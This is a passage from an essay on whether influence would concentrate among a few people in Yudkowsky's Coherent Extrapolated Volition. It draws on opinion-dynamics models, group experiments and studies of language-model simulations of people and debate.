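### Listening only to people who are close

In another family of models, people ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) describes one by Deffuant and Weisbuch, in which people meet in pairs and move their opinions closer together only if the difference is below a threshold. A high threshold leads to agreement, while a low one splits the group into camps.

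Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start at 40, 50 and 60 on a scale of opinion. When two people meet, they both move to the midpoint between them, provided they are less than 15 points apart. If Ben meets Ana first, they both move to 45, and Chloe is now too far away to influence either of them. If he meets Chloe first, they both move to 55, and Ana is the one too far away.

The average is 50 either way, because one person always moves up by as much as the other moves down, so all three would have equal influence if the AI took the average. But if the AI needed only two of the three to agree before acting, the result would be 45 or 55 depending on whom Ben met first, and whoever arranged the meetings could choose which.

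People's unwillingness to listen would limit how many of them a single persuader could win over. It would also keep them from hearing good arguments, and "grown up farther together" presumably means overcoming some of that unwillingness.

### When success breeds confidence

The discussion so far has assumed that people always listen to one another in the same proportions. *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks* (Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which people's self-confidence changes. A group discusses a series of issues, each by DeGroot's method. After each issue, the weight each person puts on their own view becomes equal to the influence they had on the result, so the more someone swayed the group, the less they listen to others on the next issue. They always divide the remaining weight among the others in the same proportions.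 The model is called DeGroot–Friedkin, after the two researchers whose ideas it combines.

Suppose Ben and Chloe each give Ana two thirds of the attention they give to other people, and give each other the remaining third. Ana divides hers equally between them. If all three were equally self-confident, their shares of influence would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Jia and colleagues call these shares centralities. When self-confidence differs, a person's influence is proportional to

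c / (1 − x)

where c is their centrality and x is the weight they put on their own view.

If all three people start with a self-weight of one third, Ana has 0.40 of the influence on the first issue, 0.44 on the second and 0.46 on the third. The shares settle at 0.5 for Ana and 0.25 for each of the others. At that point, the formula gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for Ana and 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 for each of the other two. Ana's 0.8 is half of the total of 1.6, so her self-weight stays at one half.

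Starting out self-confident doesn't help in the long run. If Ana began with a self-weight of 0.9 and the others with 0.05 each, her influence would fall to 0.53 by the tenth issue and then approach the same 0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that, in a group of three or more where attention can pass from anyone to anyone else, the final shares depend only on who listens to whom. The exception is when someone starts with a self-weight of exactly 1, because that person never listens to the others and stays in charge permanently. Between two people, the initial division of influence persists.

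If each person has one unit of attention to give to others, influence ends up equal only if everyone also receives one unit from others. A star network, where all attention goes to or from one person at the centre, is the other extreme. If Ben and Chloe listen only to Ana, her share of influence rises to 0.85 by the tenth issue and 0.98 by the hundredth, and keeps rising towards 1.

In this group of three, if Ben and Chloe each give Ana a share p of the attention they give to others, her final influence is p/(2 − p). Her influence rises faster as p grows. It is a third when p is a half, a half when p is two thirds, and 82 per cent when p is nine tenths.

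Real networks are rarely star-shaped. Jia and colleagues applied the model to 21 managers at an American manufacturer, using records of who asked whom for advice. They simulated 27,000 different starting points, and all led to the same final shares of influence. The most influential manager ended with 23.6 per cent, compared with a centrality of 20.5 per cent. The manager who advised the most people wasn't the most influential, because influence also depends on who is asking. Four managers whom nobody consulted ended with no influence.

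By the measure used for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the managers' centralities amount to about 9.1 effective members and their final shares to about 8.2. Growing self-confidence therefore added only a little to the inequality, most of which came from the pattern of who asked whom.

The model's results don't depend much on when people adjust their self-confidence. *Opinion Dynamics and Social Power Evolution* (2017) finds the same final shares of influence whether they adjust it after every exchange or after every issue. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports changes in influence in small groups of real people that fit the theory. Attachment to starting views may concentrate influence further, since earlier simulations that included it showed a stronger tendency towards one-person rule.

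People can adjust their confidence in this way only if they notice how much influence they had. That is plausible on a board of directors but much less so among eight billion people, although Jia and colleagues describe how people in a large network could work out their own influence from the people they affect. CEV could supply this knowledge directly, since members who "knew more" might know exactly how much each of them had swayed the rest. Those who had swayed the most might then stop listening to the others.

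### Early luck

The DeGroot–Friedkin model is deterministic, but in other models chance determines who gains the most influence. Suppose new listeners arrive one at a time, and each permanently joins one speaker's audience with a probability proportional to its size. This is an urn model that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923, with listeners in place of balls.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe start with one listener each, every possible final division of the audience among them is equally likely. Early arrivals matter most, because Ana's second listener doubles her audience, while her thousandth hardly changes it. The shares eventually settle, and one speaker ends up with more than 90 per cent of the listeners only 3 per cent of the time.

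In a large group, luck of this kind does little harm. If eight billion speakers started with one listener each, the effective number of speakers would eventually be about four billion, and the luckiest speaker would have about 23 times an equal share.

The outcome changes if the attraction of a large audience grows faster than its size. For example, if the chance of choosing a speaker is proportional to the square of their audience, one speaker gets every new listener after some point. The other speakers attract only a finite number, as Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024) explain in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*.

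A lead of 10 per cent shows the difference. Let Ana have 1,100 listeners and Ben 1,000:

- If attraction is proportional to audience, Ana keeps about 52 per cent, give or take a few points.
- If it is proportional to the square of the audience, she is almost certain to get practically everyone.
- If it is proportional to the square root, her lead fades and both end up with half.

A small percentage lead is much safer in a large group. Ana would win the second contest about 88 per cent of the time with only 110 listeners to Ben's 100, and about 65 per cent of the time with 11 to his 10.

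*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives exact conditions for someone to gain a monopoly or a permanent lead. If a person's attraction is proportional to the size of their audience raised to some power, a monopoly is certain when the power is above 1 and impossible otherwise. For any power above one half, someone eventually takes the lead and never loses it. Between one half and 1, however, the leader's share approaches everyone else's, so the lead hardly matters.

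### Which of these would happen in CEV

Nobody knows how a speaker's ability to attract new listeners would grow with the size of their audience in an extrapolation. Ordinary word of mouth might make it roughly proportional to audience size, since each listener can recruit others. It could grow faster than that if people also took a speaker's popularity as a reason to agree, or more slowly if they got bored of hearing the same person or looked for views they hadn't heard. A designer could slow this growth by hiding how many people already agreed with each speaker.

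Yudkowsky's rule about unpredictable wishes would give some protection against luck. Suppose the square rule holds and Ana, Ben and Chloe start out equal. If the AI predicts many possible histories, one person dominates in each, and each of the three does so in about a third of them. The predictions disagree, so the AI should leave the question open.

The same rule doesn't help in a star network, where Ana wins in every history. It also fails when somebody starts with a solid lead. If Ana starts with 1,100 listeners against 1,000, she wins about 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the AI would see almost no unpredictability and have no reason to hold back. The rule works best when chance decides who wins, which isn't the case for people who are famous or well connected before the extrapolation begins.

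The AI might also decline to model some kinds of influence. Yudkowsky expected that members' volitions might judge some ways of spreading ideas "not worth extrapolating", such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He wrote that social forces would be counted "if we want them to be". The result therefore depends on when the AI consults those volitions. If it does so after the members have grown up together, Ana's followers may well approve of the process that made them her followers.

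It would be safer if the AI first extrapolated each member alone and asked which kinds of influence they would accept, then extrapolated everyone together using only those. Yudkowsky already has it ask whether Fred wants a desire included before it asks what kind of AI Fred wants. But he wanted to avoid extrapolating people alone, as if in padded cells, and today's persuaders have already shaped them to some extent. Their isolation would matter less here, though, because they would be choosing only the rules and not the outcome.

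Cutting out too much influence would also have a drawback. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to be nice. If the other 80 per cent could become kinder by living among them, an extrapolation without much contact would leave the majority selfish. Giving the kind minority a large share of the influence might be the best thing that could happen to everyone else. But a minority would still dominate, and an extrapolation that allowed this much influence would help a cruel minority just as much.

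### Learning and manipulation

It would help if the AI could let people learn from one another but prevent them from manipulating one another. The models can't be used to distinguish learning from manipulation, because they include how much Ben listens to Ana but not why.

An AI that can rerun an extrapolation could test how much of a person's influence comes from their arguments. Suppose shifting Ana's starting view by one point moves the group's final view by 0.6 points. The AI could then repeat the test with the same arguments but no names attached. If the final view now moved by only 0.35 points, the other 0.25 would have come from who Ana was rather than what she argued. The AI could also remove repetition, so that Ben heard each argument only once, however many people passed it on.

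Checking that everything Ana said was true wouldn't be enough. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study persuaders who change people's beliefs by offering a way to interpret evidence. For example, suppose everyone knows that the forest burned in six of the past ten years, but not in the last four. Ana could present the four years without fire as proof that the new wardens are doing a good job, while Chloe could describe them as a lull before the next run of fires. Neither needs to lie or hide anything, and either could sound convincing to someone who hadn't heard the other.

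A much better test would be to give Ben both interpretations, along with the best ones that nobody in the group had thought of. If he still moved toward Ana's view, he would probably have done so without her. Her measured influence would then be zero, like Dora's when she told Fred the truth about box B. For this purpose, the most useful way to distinguish learning from manipulation is probably to define learning as a change that would have happened whoever did the teaching.

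The test is too strict because it excludes some personal influence that people value. Fred might have learned patience from his grandmother but not from a stranger who made the same points. An extrapolation without names would remove the part of her influence that came from who she was, along with the influence of any demagogue. Fred could ask the AI to preserve his grandmother's influence, and most people would probably want similar exceptions. But Ana's followers would want one for her too. If millions of people sincerely chose her as the person they wanted to grow up with, the AI would have to either overrule them or let her have the influence.

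## What experiments with human groups show

How far discussion concentrates influence depends on how people respond to one another, which is an assumption in the models. Experiments can measure those responses, at least in people as they are now. No experiment has tested CEV itself, but several have tested assumptions behind it, such as that a group's agreement reflects what its members wanted.

### Songs in parallel worlds

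If everyone in an extrapolation came to admire the same idea, it would be hard to tell whether the idea was good or had become popular early by luck. The obvious test is to repeat the process from the start and see whether the same idea wins. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to do this for pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

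In one experiment, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly divided the rest into eight groups and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each group.

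The researchers ran two such experiments, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most popular at the top.

People tended to follow the crowd when choosing songs. In the first experiment reported in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), visitors who could see the download counts had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to whichever song was most popular at the time, and about a 7 per cent chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the figures were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

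Success also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. In the second experiment, it was 0.19 among people who couldn't see the counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds where people could. In the first experiment's eight worlds, it was between 0.28 and 0.42. The two experiments drew on somewhat different visitors, but the researchers doubt this had much effect. They found the same pattern with the sum of squared shares, the quantity used to calculate the effective number of members.

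Judging by these figures, a song's attraction may have grown roughly in proportion to its audience. In the urn model, if 48 songs start with one listener each and attract new ones in proportion to their audience, the Gini coefficient ends up averaging about 0.49. It averaged about 0.50 in the second experiment's worlds. If attraction had grown with the square of the audience, one song should have taken nearly all the downloads, but inequality levelled off long before that. The match with the urn model may be a coincidence, though, because some songs were better than others and the popular ones had the best places on the page.

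A song's quality still affected its success. The researchers measured quality by how many people downloaded a song when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. This unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

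An AI that looked at only one of these worlds would think it had found out what people like. Under Yudkowsky's rule about unpredictable wishes, the AI would compare many worlds and act only on the clearest cases. That approach seems about right.

A song's success might also depend less on luck when people are better informed. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more international and more often male. Success was about as unequal as before but seemed more predictable. They suspect this is because people in the new worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, up from 3.5, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The evidence is thin, since only two of the new worlds showed download counts. But at least half of the visitors in the first two experiments listened to no more than one song, while members who "thought faster" could listen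 to all 48 before looking at anyone else's choices.

That wouldn't help if they were misled about what other people had chosen. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment in which 12,207 people used a similar site after the researchers had reversed the songs' displayed popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Someone who controlled what extrapolated members believed about one another's views might be able to make a view popular in the same way, without changing any of the arguments.

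The experiments measured which songs gained an audience, so they are only indirect evidence about which people gain influence. Early visitors had an advantage because all later visitors saw their downloads. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where people encounter critics and advertising and can talk with friends.

### Whether groups move towards their advantaged members

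Deliberative Polls are much closer to the careful reflection that CEV involves than choosing songs on a website is. The organisers invite a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material and assign them at random to small, lightly moderated groups. Between discussions, the participants question panels of experts. They fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after the event, and nobody asks them to vote or reach an agreement.

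Critics of such events expect the discussion to favour men, the well educated and the well off, who are often more assertive and listened to more. Political scientists tested this with data from 21 polls, 16 of them in Britain or the United States. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups of about 15 people. They covered 139 policy issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

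For each combination, the researchers put people's views on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the group's average moved towards the starting average of its advantaged members. This is the domination score, and it is negative if the group moved away. Suppose a group's average starts at 0.6 and the average among its men starts at 0.8. The score is +0.03 if the group ends at 0.63 and −0.03 if it ends at 0.57.

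The average score was 0.008 for gender, −0.013 for education, almost zero for income, and −0.015 for people who were advantaged in all three ways. A group of 20 people would score −0.015 if just three of them each moved a tenth of the scale away from the advantaged members' starting view. For each type of advantage, slightly fewer than half of the combinations moved towards that view.

The average participant's view on an issue moved by about a fifth of the scale, so this wasn't because people refused to change their minds. Men and women moved towards each other, as did people with more and less education and people with higher and lower incomes. In each case the advantaged group moved slightly further.

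The result is good evidence against domination by a broad class of people, but weaker evidence against domination by individuals. If a forceful person led each group, and forceful people were equally likely to come from either side, the average score would still be near zero. Two other findings count against this explanation. The scores for separate groups were clustered closely around zero, whereas forceful leaders would have pushed many groups far to one side or the other. Differences within groups also hardly shrank. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely views are spread, fell by 0.013 on average, or about 5 per cent for a group with a middling spread of 0.245. In DeGroot's model, where people keep averaging one another's views, it would eventually fall to zero. The participants behaved more like people who stay attached to their starting views, although they might have converged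 further if they had kept talking.

The researchers compare people's views with their "full-consideration attitudes", meaning what they would think with unlimited information and reflection. This is close to an extrapolated volition on a question of policy. Nobody can observe these attitudes, so the researchers rely on a plausible but indirect inference. They found no consistent drift towards agreement, extremes or the views of the advantaged, and infer that people were weighing the merits. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) gives this some support by linking changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. It also finds that this link varies with how an argument's quality is judged.

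CEV would lack one of the polls' main protections against pressure to conform. The researchers think that asking a group for a decision, or letting people announce their conclusions during the discussion, encourages them to go along with the others. They note that other kinds of organised discussion sometimes produce strong domination. CEV acts only where people's wishes agree, so members who knew this would have a reason to press one another for agreement. The AI could extrapolate them as though they didn't know it, much as Arbital proposes for the contributors' veto.

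### Seeming competent

Many groups do have to produce a single answer, and someone has to decide whose to use. In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) argue that dominant people gain influence because their behaviour makes them look competent. In one study, they filmed groups competing to solve maths problems, which let them check who was actually good at maths. According to the psychology site PsyBlog, there was a big gap between how competent the leaders were and how competent the others thought they were.

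Even a passing frame of mind can affect who gains status. The Association for Psychological Science's *Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top* describes experiments by Kilduff and Galinsky in which some people began in a "promotion-focused" state, thinking about what they hoped to achieve. Each group then had 20 minutes to rank 13 items, such as a company's employees and industry contacts, by importance. Afterwards, the promotion-focused people had higher status in their groups, and their teammates rated them as more proactive. In later experiments, people gained status after a writing exercise that made them feel more powerful or happier.

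The researchers chose who received which prompt, so the extra status presumably had little to do with ability. Mood seems to have affected whom other people trusted here, while Marcello worried that it might change which arguments a person came to trust.

These impressions might not survive longer acquaintance. Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019) describes a study of student groups over a whole semester. At first, students could gain status either by being aggressive or by earning respect for their skill. Aggression lost its hold in the weeks after the groups formed, while respect for skill raised students' status strongly over the semester. (Status is a reasonable stand-in for influence here, since Cheng et al. (2013) describe social rank in terms of influence over resources, conflicts and group decisions.)

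This suggests that a long extrapolation would protect better than a short one against people who only seem competent. Members who "knew more" might recognise them at once. But a long extrapolation offers no protection against people who really are competent, and respect may be a more secure basis for influence than fear. It's also unclear how a group would find out that it had trusted the wrong person about values, because it couldn't check the answer as it could with a maths problem.

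### Estimates and networks

Researchers have studied how people influence one another's factual estimates more precisely than how they influence one another's values. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes 12 sessions with 12 Zurich students each. The students answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so they gained nothing by conforming.

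When students in an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues could see other people's estimates, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. The researchers scored each group from 0, if the truth lay outside the range of all 12 estimates, to 6, if it lay between the middle two, and social influence lowered the score by about one point.

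A simple identity explains how a group can agree more without getting closer to the truth:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Collective error, average individual error and diversity are all measured in squared units. Suppose the true answer is 50, and Ana, Ben and Chloe guess 40, 55 and 70. Their average guess is 55, so the collective error is 5², or 25. The average individual error, which is the average squared distance of their guesses from the truth, is 175. Diversity, which is the average squared distance of their guesses from 55, is 150. If they all change their guesses to 55, diversity falls to zero and the average individual error falls to 25, but the collective error is still 25.

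Lorenz and colleagues treat the students' extra confidence as misleading. That is right about their confidence in the group, but a little harsh about their confidence in their own estimates. If diversity falls and the collective error doesn't rise, the typical person's estimate has improved. An outside observer is worse off, because 12 similar answers seem to confirm one another when they are partly copies. An AI that measured coherence by counting similar volitions could also mistake partly copied volitions for independent agreement.

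The group's answer also depends heavily on how individual answers are combined. The true number of murders was 198. The students' first estimates had a median of 170, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary average to 838. A few students noticed that extreme guesses could move the group's average and entered absurdly large numbers to see how far it would go. The researchers removed those answers from the analysis.

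In these sessions, everyone saw the same information about the whole group, so nobody had a privileged position. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested what happens when somebody has one. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group without social influence, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in food. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, discussion improved the group's estimates in decentralised networks and made them worse in centralised ones.

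The first of these results conflicts less with what Lorenz and colleagues found than it seems to. Their groups' collective error fell slightly when people saw the average, but not by enough to be convincing. Influence can improve a group's estimate if the people who know most hold on to their views while others give way, but it makes the estimate worse if the people who know least are the most stubborn.

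A centralised network doesn't always do harm either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and found that the effect of centralisation depended on what people believed before they influenced one another.

Suppose five people guess 20, 25, 30, 35 and 190, so their average is 60, and one of them, chosen at random, gets most of the group's attention. If the truth is 50, the average has a four in five chance of moving in the right direction, because four of the five people would pull it down. If the truth is 100, the chance is only one in five, because only the person who guessed 190 would pull it up.

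For CEV, the group's dependence on one person matters more than its accuracy. A central member's influence would make the outcome depend on that member's starting view even when the question has no true answer. Ordinary conversation can have the same effect even when no one is formally at the centre, since talkative and persuasive people attract more than their share of attention.

### A machine as mediator

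An AI could reduce this problem by passing messages between people who never meet. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of such a system, which they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question, and the system used these opinions to draft statements that the group might endorse. The members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it.

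Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those written by human mediators, and groups often moved closer to a shared view. The successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. This is encouraging for minorities, because a mediator built only to win approval could have ignored their views.

The experiment doesn't show that the members had equal influence on one another, or that the machine had none. Nobody in such a group can interrupt or talk over anyone else, so a forceful manner gives little advantage, but a member who writes well might still have one. The machine also chooses the words that everyone considers, much as GPT-4 wrote the stories behind the moral graph. If its drafts consistently favored one view, thousands of separate groups could all move toward that view and seem to have reached it independently.

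### From a weekend to a lifetime

A Deliberative Poll lasts a few days, and the students in Zurich needed only minutes for each question, but Yudkowsky imagined people growing up together for fifty years. An effect too small to notice in an experiment could become very large over that time.

An experiment that measures one discussion can't show whether an effect would fade or build up over further discussions. The polls' average score for gender was 0.008. If a group's men start 0.2 away from the group's average, a shift of 0.008 closes 4 per cent of the gap, which hardly matters. But if the men never changed their views and every further discussion closed another 4 per cent of what was left, 50 discussions would close 87 per cent of the gap. This isn't a forecast, because the men in the polls did change their views.

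The experiments also included too few people to show much about rare ability. Among eight billion people, 8,000 are in the most persuasive one in a million, but a random sample of 5,736 would have less than a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of them. The polls compared broad classes, such as men and women, or people above and below the median income. The researchers estimated that there would still be almost no domination if only a fifth of each group were advantaged, but a fifth of a group is very different from one exceptional person.

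Extrapolation would change everyone's abilities, and no experiment with ordinary people can show whether that would widen the gaps between them. It could make members better at noticing flattery and checking claims for themselves, but it could equally make the best persuaders more persuasive.

Comparisons between ways of organising a discussion are more likely to carry over to an extrapolation than the size of any effect. Sorting songs by popularity and giving one person a central place in a network both changed what groups did, without making any member more or less able. This supports hiding how many people hold each view, and a designer could also spread attention more evenly and ask for people's conclusions in private. These precautions would be easy to include. Experiments with present-day groups can't show whether they would still work after fifty years, on people much cleverer than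 any participant so far.

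## How simulated societies could test the question

A computer simulation can cover fifty years in a society whose members are far cleverer than anyone alive. It can also run the same society twice with one person changed, which nobody can do with real people. No one seems to have published a simulation of CEV itself, but researchers have built many of the parts such a simulation would need.

### Setting up the test

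A simulated society could have 100 members. Each starts with a view between 0 and 100 on each of several questions, such as how much of a forest to leave wild, and with scores for knowledge, reasoning, persuasiveness and patience. A network records how much attention each member gives to each of the others. If the members will bargain, each also needs a fallback in case they can't agree.

A run has up to four steps:

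- Upgrade: each member learns more and reflects alone.
- Discussion: members exchange arguments for a set number of rounds and revise their views.
- Combination: the program turns their final views into one collective result.
- Rewriting, which is optional: members choose the rules for the next run, including who takes part and with what weight.

To measure Ana's influence, the researchers change her starting view, keep everyone else's the same and rerun the procedure. They might try 20 starting views spread across the scale, then do the same for the other 99 members. If they also combine everyone's views after 5 rounds, 10 rounds and so on, they can see how the effective number of members changes over time.

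These runs might show that Ana dominates but not why. Her influence might come from her persuasiveness, her place in the network or a starting view that others find easy to accept. The most important control is therefore to shuffle the ability scores among the members while keeping their views and the network fixed. If Chloe receives Ana's persuasiveness and gains her influence too, ability is the cause. If Ana keeps her influence, it comes from her position or her views.

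Other controls isolate the remaining routes to domination. The researchers can switch off discussion, as *Simulating Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making with Generative Agents in Urban Planning* (2024) did by comparing simulated residents who received one another's opinions with residents who didn't. The upgrade can leave abilities unchanged, bring everyone to the same level or multiply each person's existing abilities. The combination step can use equal weights, weights based on merit or the Nash bargaining rule.

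With and without rewriting, that makes 36 versions of the procedure. Running each version 2,000 times for each of ten ways of assigning the abilities would take 720,000 runs. An ordinary laptop could do this if the members were represented only by numbers. If they were language models that each wrote one message per round for 20 rounds, they would write 720 million messages. A smaller test with ten members could compare the full procedure with three controls (shuffled ability, equalised ability and no discussion) in 800 runs and 120,000 messages.

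### Telling domination from chaos

The researchers should decide what each result would mean before they see any. They also need one more control, a change that shouldn't affect the results, such as rewording the question.

| | Changing one member's start | Rewording the question | Shuffling ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable members dominate | The result follows a few members and hardly responds to the rest | Little effect | Influence moves with the ability |
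| Capable members don't dominate | The result follows many members slightly, or nobody at all | Little effect | Little effect on who has influence |
| Values are chaotic | The result changes a lot, in no consistent direction | The result changes just as much | No stable pattern |

The researchers should count a change in the result as a member's influence only if, on average over many reruns, the result moves predictably with that member's starting view. Otherwise, they could easily mistake a chaotic process for an equal one. Suppose that raising any member's starting view by 20 points changes the result by about 16 points, but the result is as likely to fall as to rise. If the researchers counted only the size of the changes, every member would appear to have the same large influence and the effective number of members would be 100, even though nobody could steer the result.

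Chaos of this kind occurs in simulated groups. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five language models discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. Identical runs gave identical results, but when the researchers changed only the wording or formatting of the scenario, the committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and many reached different decisions. Decisions were often less sensitive to these changes when the models judged independently, so discussion seems to have amplified the differences. Limiting the models' memory to the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 reduced the drift in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

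Identical runs on commercial systems came out differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. At the rate Shimao and colleagues estimated for one scenario, the distance between repeated runs grew from round 3 to round 20 by a factor of about five for a committee of different models and about 1.5 for a committee of identical models. Anyone measuring influence on such a system would have to average over many runs, or they might credit Ana with a change that would have happened anyway.

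A follow-up offers a good procedure for tracing a single change. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, first reran each discussion unchanged and required an exact match. They then nudged the model slightly at a point where it had almost chosen a different word, and followed what happened. All 16 unchanged reruns matched to the end. In 15 runs where a nudge had altered the wording, the later text always differed, but only three runs ended in a different decision. (They picked those 15 because the wording had changed, so this doesn't tell us how often a random nudge would matter.)

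Random error in the estimates of members' influence can also make the effective number of members too low. Suppose 100 members each have 1 per cent of the influence, and the estimate for each is typically wrong by one percentage point. The squared errors add up, so the effective number comes out at about 50 instead of 100. Running a society of identical members would show how far random error alone lowers the figure. The effective number also becomes meaningless if everyone reaches the same answer from any starting point, because there is then almost no influence to divide into shares. The researchers should therefore report total influence alongside it. They should also report the combined share of the most capable tenth, since a large class can dominate without lowering the effective number much.

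### Members made of numbers

The simplest members of a simulated society are those in the mathematical models, which represent each person as a view and a rule for changing it. Anyone can check every step of these models, and a researcher can try thousands of rules in an afternoon.

The drawback is that the rule people are assumed to follow largely determines the answer. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, changing only how attached each was to a starting view varied the effective number of members from 1 to 2.9. We can't learn which rule people actually follow by running those models more times.

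Simulated societies can still help show which assumptions matter. Domination under nearly every plausible rule would be a strong warning about the procedure, but it would be much less worrying if it appeared only when people were far more open-minded than anyone in the experiments.

### How well language models imitate individuals

Members could instead be language models, each told to answer as a particular person. They can make arguments the researchers never thought of and respond to the content of what others say. But for this test, each one must resemble its own person, not just people in general.

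The best-known early attempt, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2024, looked promising. They built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the agents reproduced participants' answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared these "digital twins" with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model given only basic facts such as age, sex and party scored 0.746. The hundreds of answers about each person's personality and preferences therefore added almost nothing to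 accuracy.

The twins did somewhat better at predicting who would give a higher or lower answer than other people. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for basic facts alone. Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. A twin can do well on the first measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with. The influence test depends on the second measure because it requires predicting how Ana differs from Ben.

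A simulation can even get the average right while getting nearly every individual wrong. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, re-examined 12 behavioural experiments with twins of the same kind. In one, changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But the correlation between each person's deviation from the average and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In a separate test on political attitudes, newer models and more information about each person improved some results but did not reliably solve this problem.

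Language models simulate whole populations better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time on opinion surveys. That might be accurate enough to test whether a broad class, such as educated people, would dominate. It helps little in testing whether one unusually persuasive person would, because the models tend to miss such exceptions.

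### How well they imitate discussion

Simulated members also have to change their minds as real people would. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them three Reddit comments on each and asked again. Six language models then predicted each person's new view.

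When the models were given a person's starting view, five of the six showed no consistent bias, but they were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. They failed when they had to infer the starting view from the person's background and personality. They also favoured neutral answers and changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

This is a serious problem for a long simulation, such as one in which people grow up together for fifty years. Even if the first round begins with people's real views, the second begins with the model's slightly wrong predictions, and the errors can build up from there. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

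The models also agreed with one another more than people did about which comments were convincing. In a simulated debate, one style of argument might therefore sway almost everyone when real listeners would have been divided, and whoever used it would appear far more influential than they should.

Simulated groups tend to agree too much as well. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions among 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Each person chatted with the other three one at a time, and gave a private opinion before and after. The researchers then ran the same groups with language models playing the participants, and the simulated groups converged much more strongly than the real ones. Training the models on human conversations reduced the excess convergence, but the models still didn't change their opinions quite as people had.

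In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), copies of a small language model debated under a neutral moderator and ended with very similar positions, although nobody told them to reach a consensus. Longer debates brought them closer still. Since CEV acts where people's wishes agree, a simulation with members like these would make humanity look much more coherent than it is.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier findings that weaker models may give way to more assertive ones, and that models abandon positions in response to objections that don't justify the change. This could be domination by forceful members or just a habit the models learned in training. People in the Deliberative Polls didn't consistently give way to more advantaged participants.

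When people and models debate together, the models don't seem especially forceful. The 2025 review *Beyond Static Responses* describes an experiment in which people and models anonymously discussed topics such as climate-friendly diets. People were six times more likely to influence one another's opinions than the models were, and the models changed their own views more often.

These faults could bias the test in opposite directions. Members who give in too easily would exaggerate the influence of stubborn ones. But if all the members drifted towards opinions built into the underlying model, their starting views would matter little, and the simulation could miss a real case of domination.

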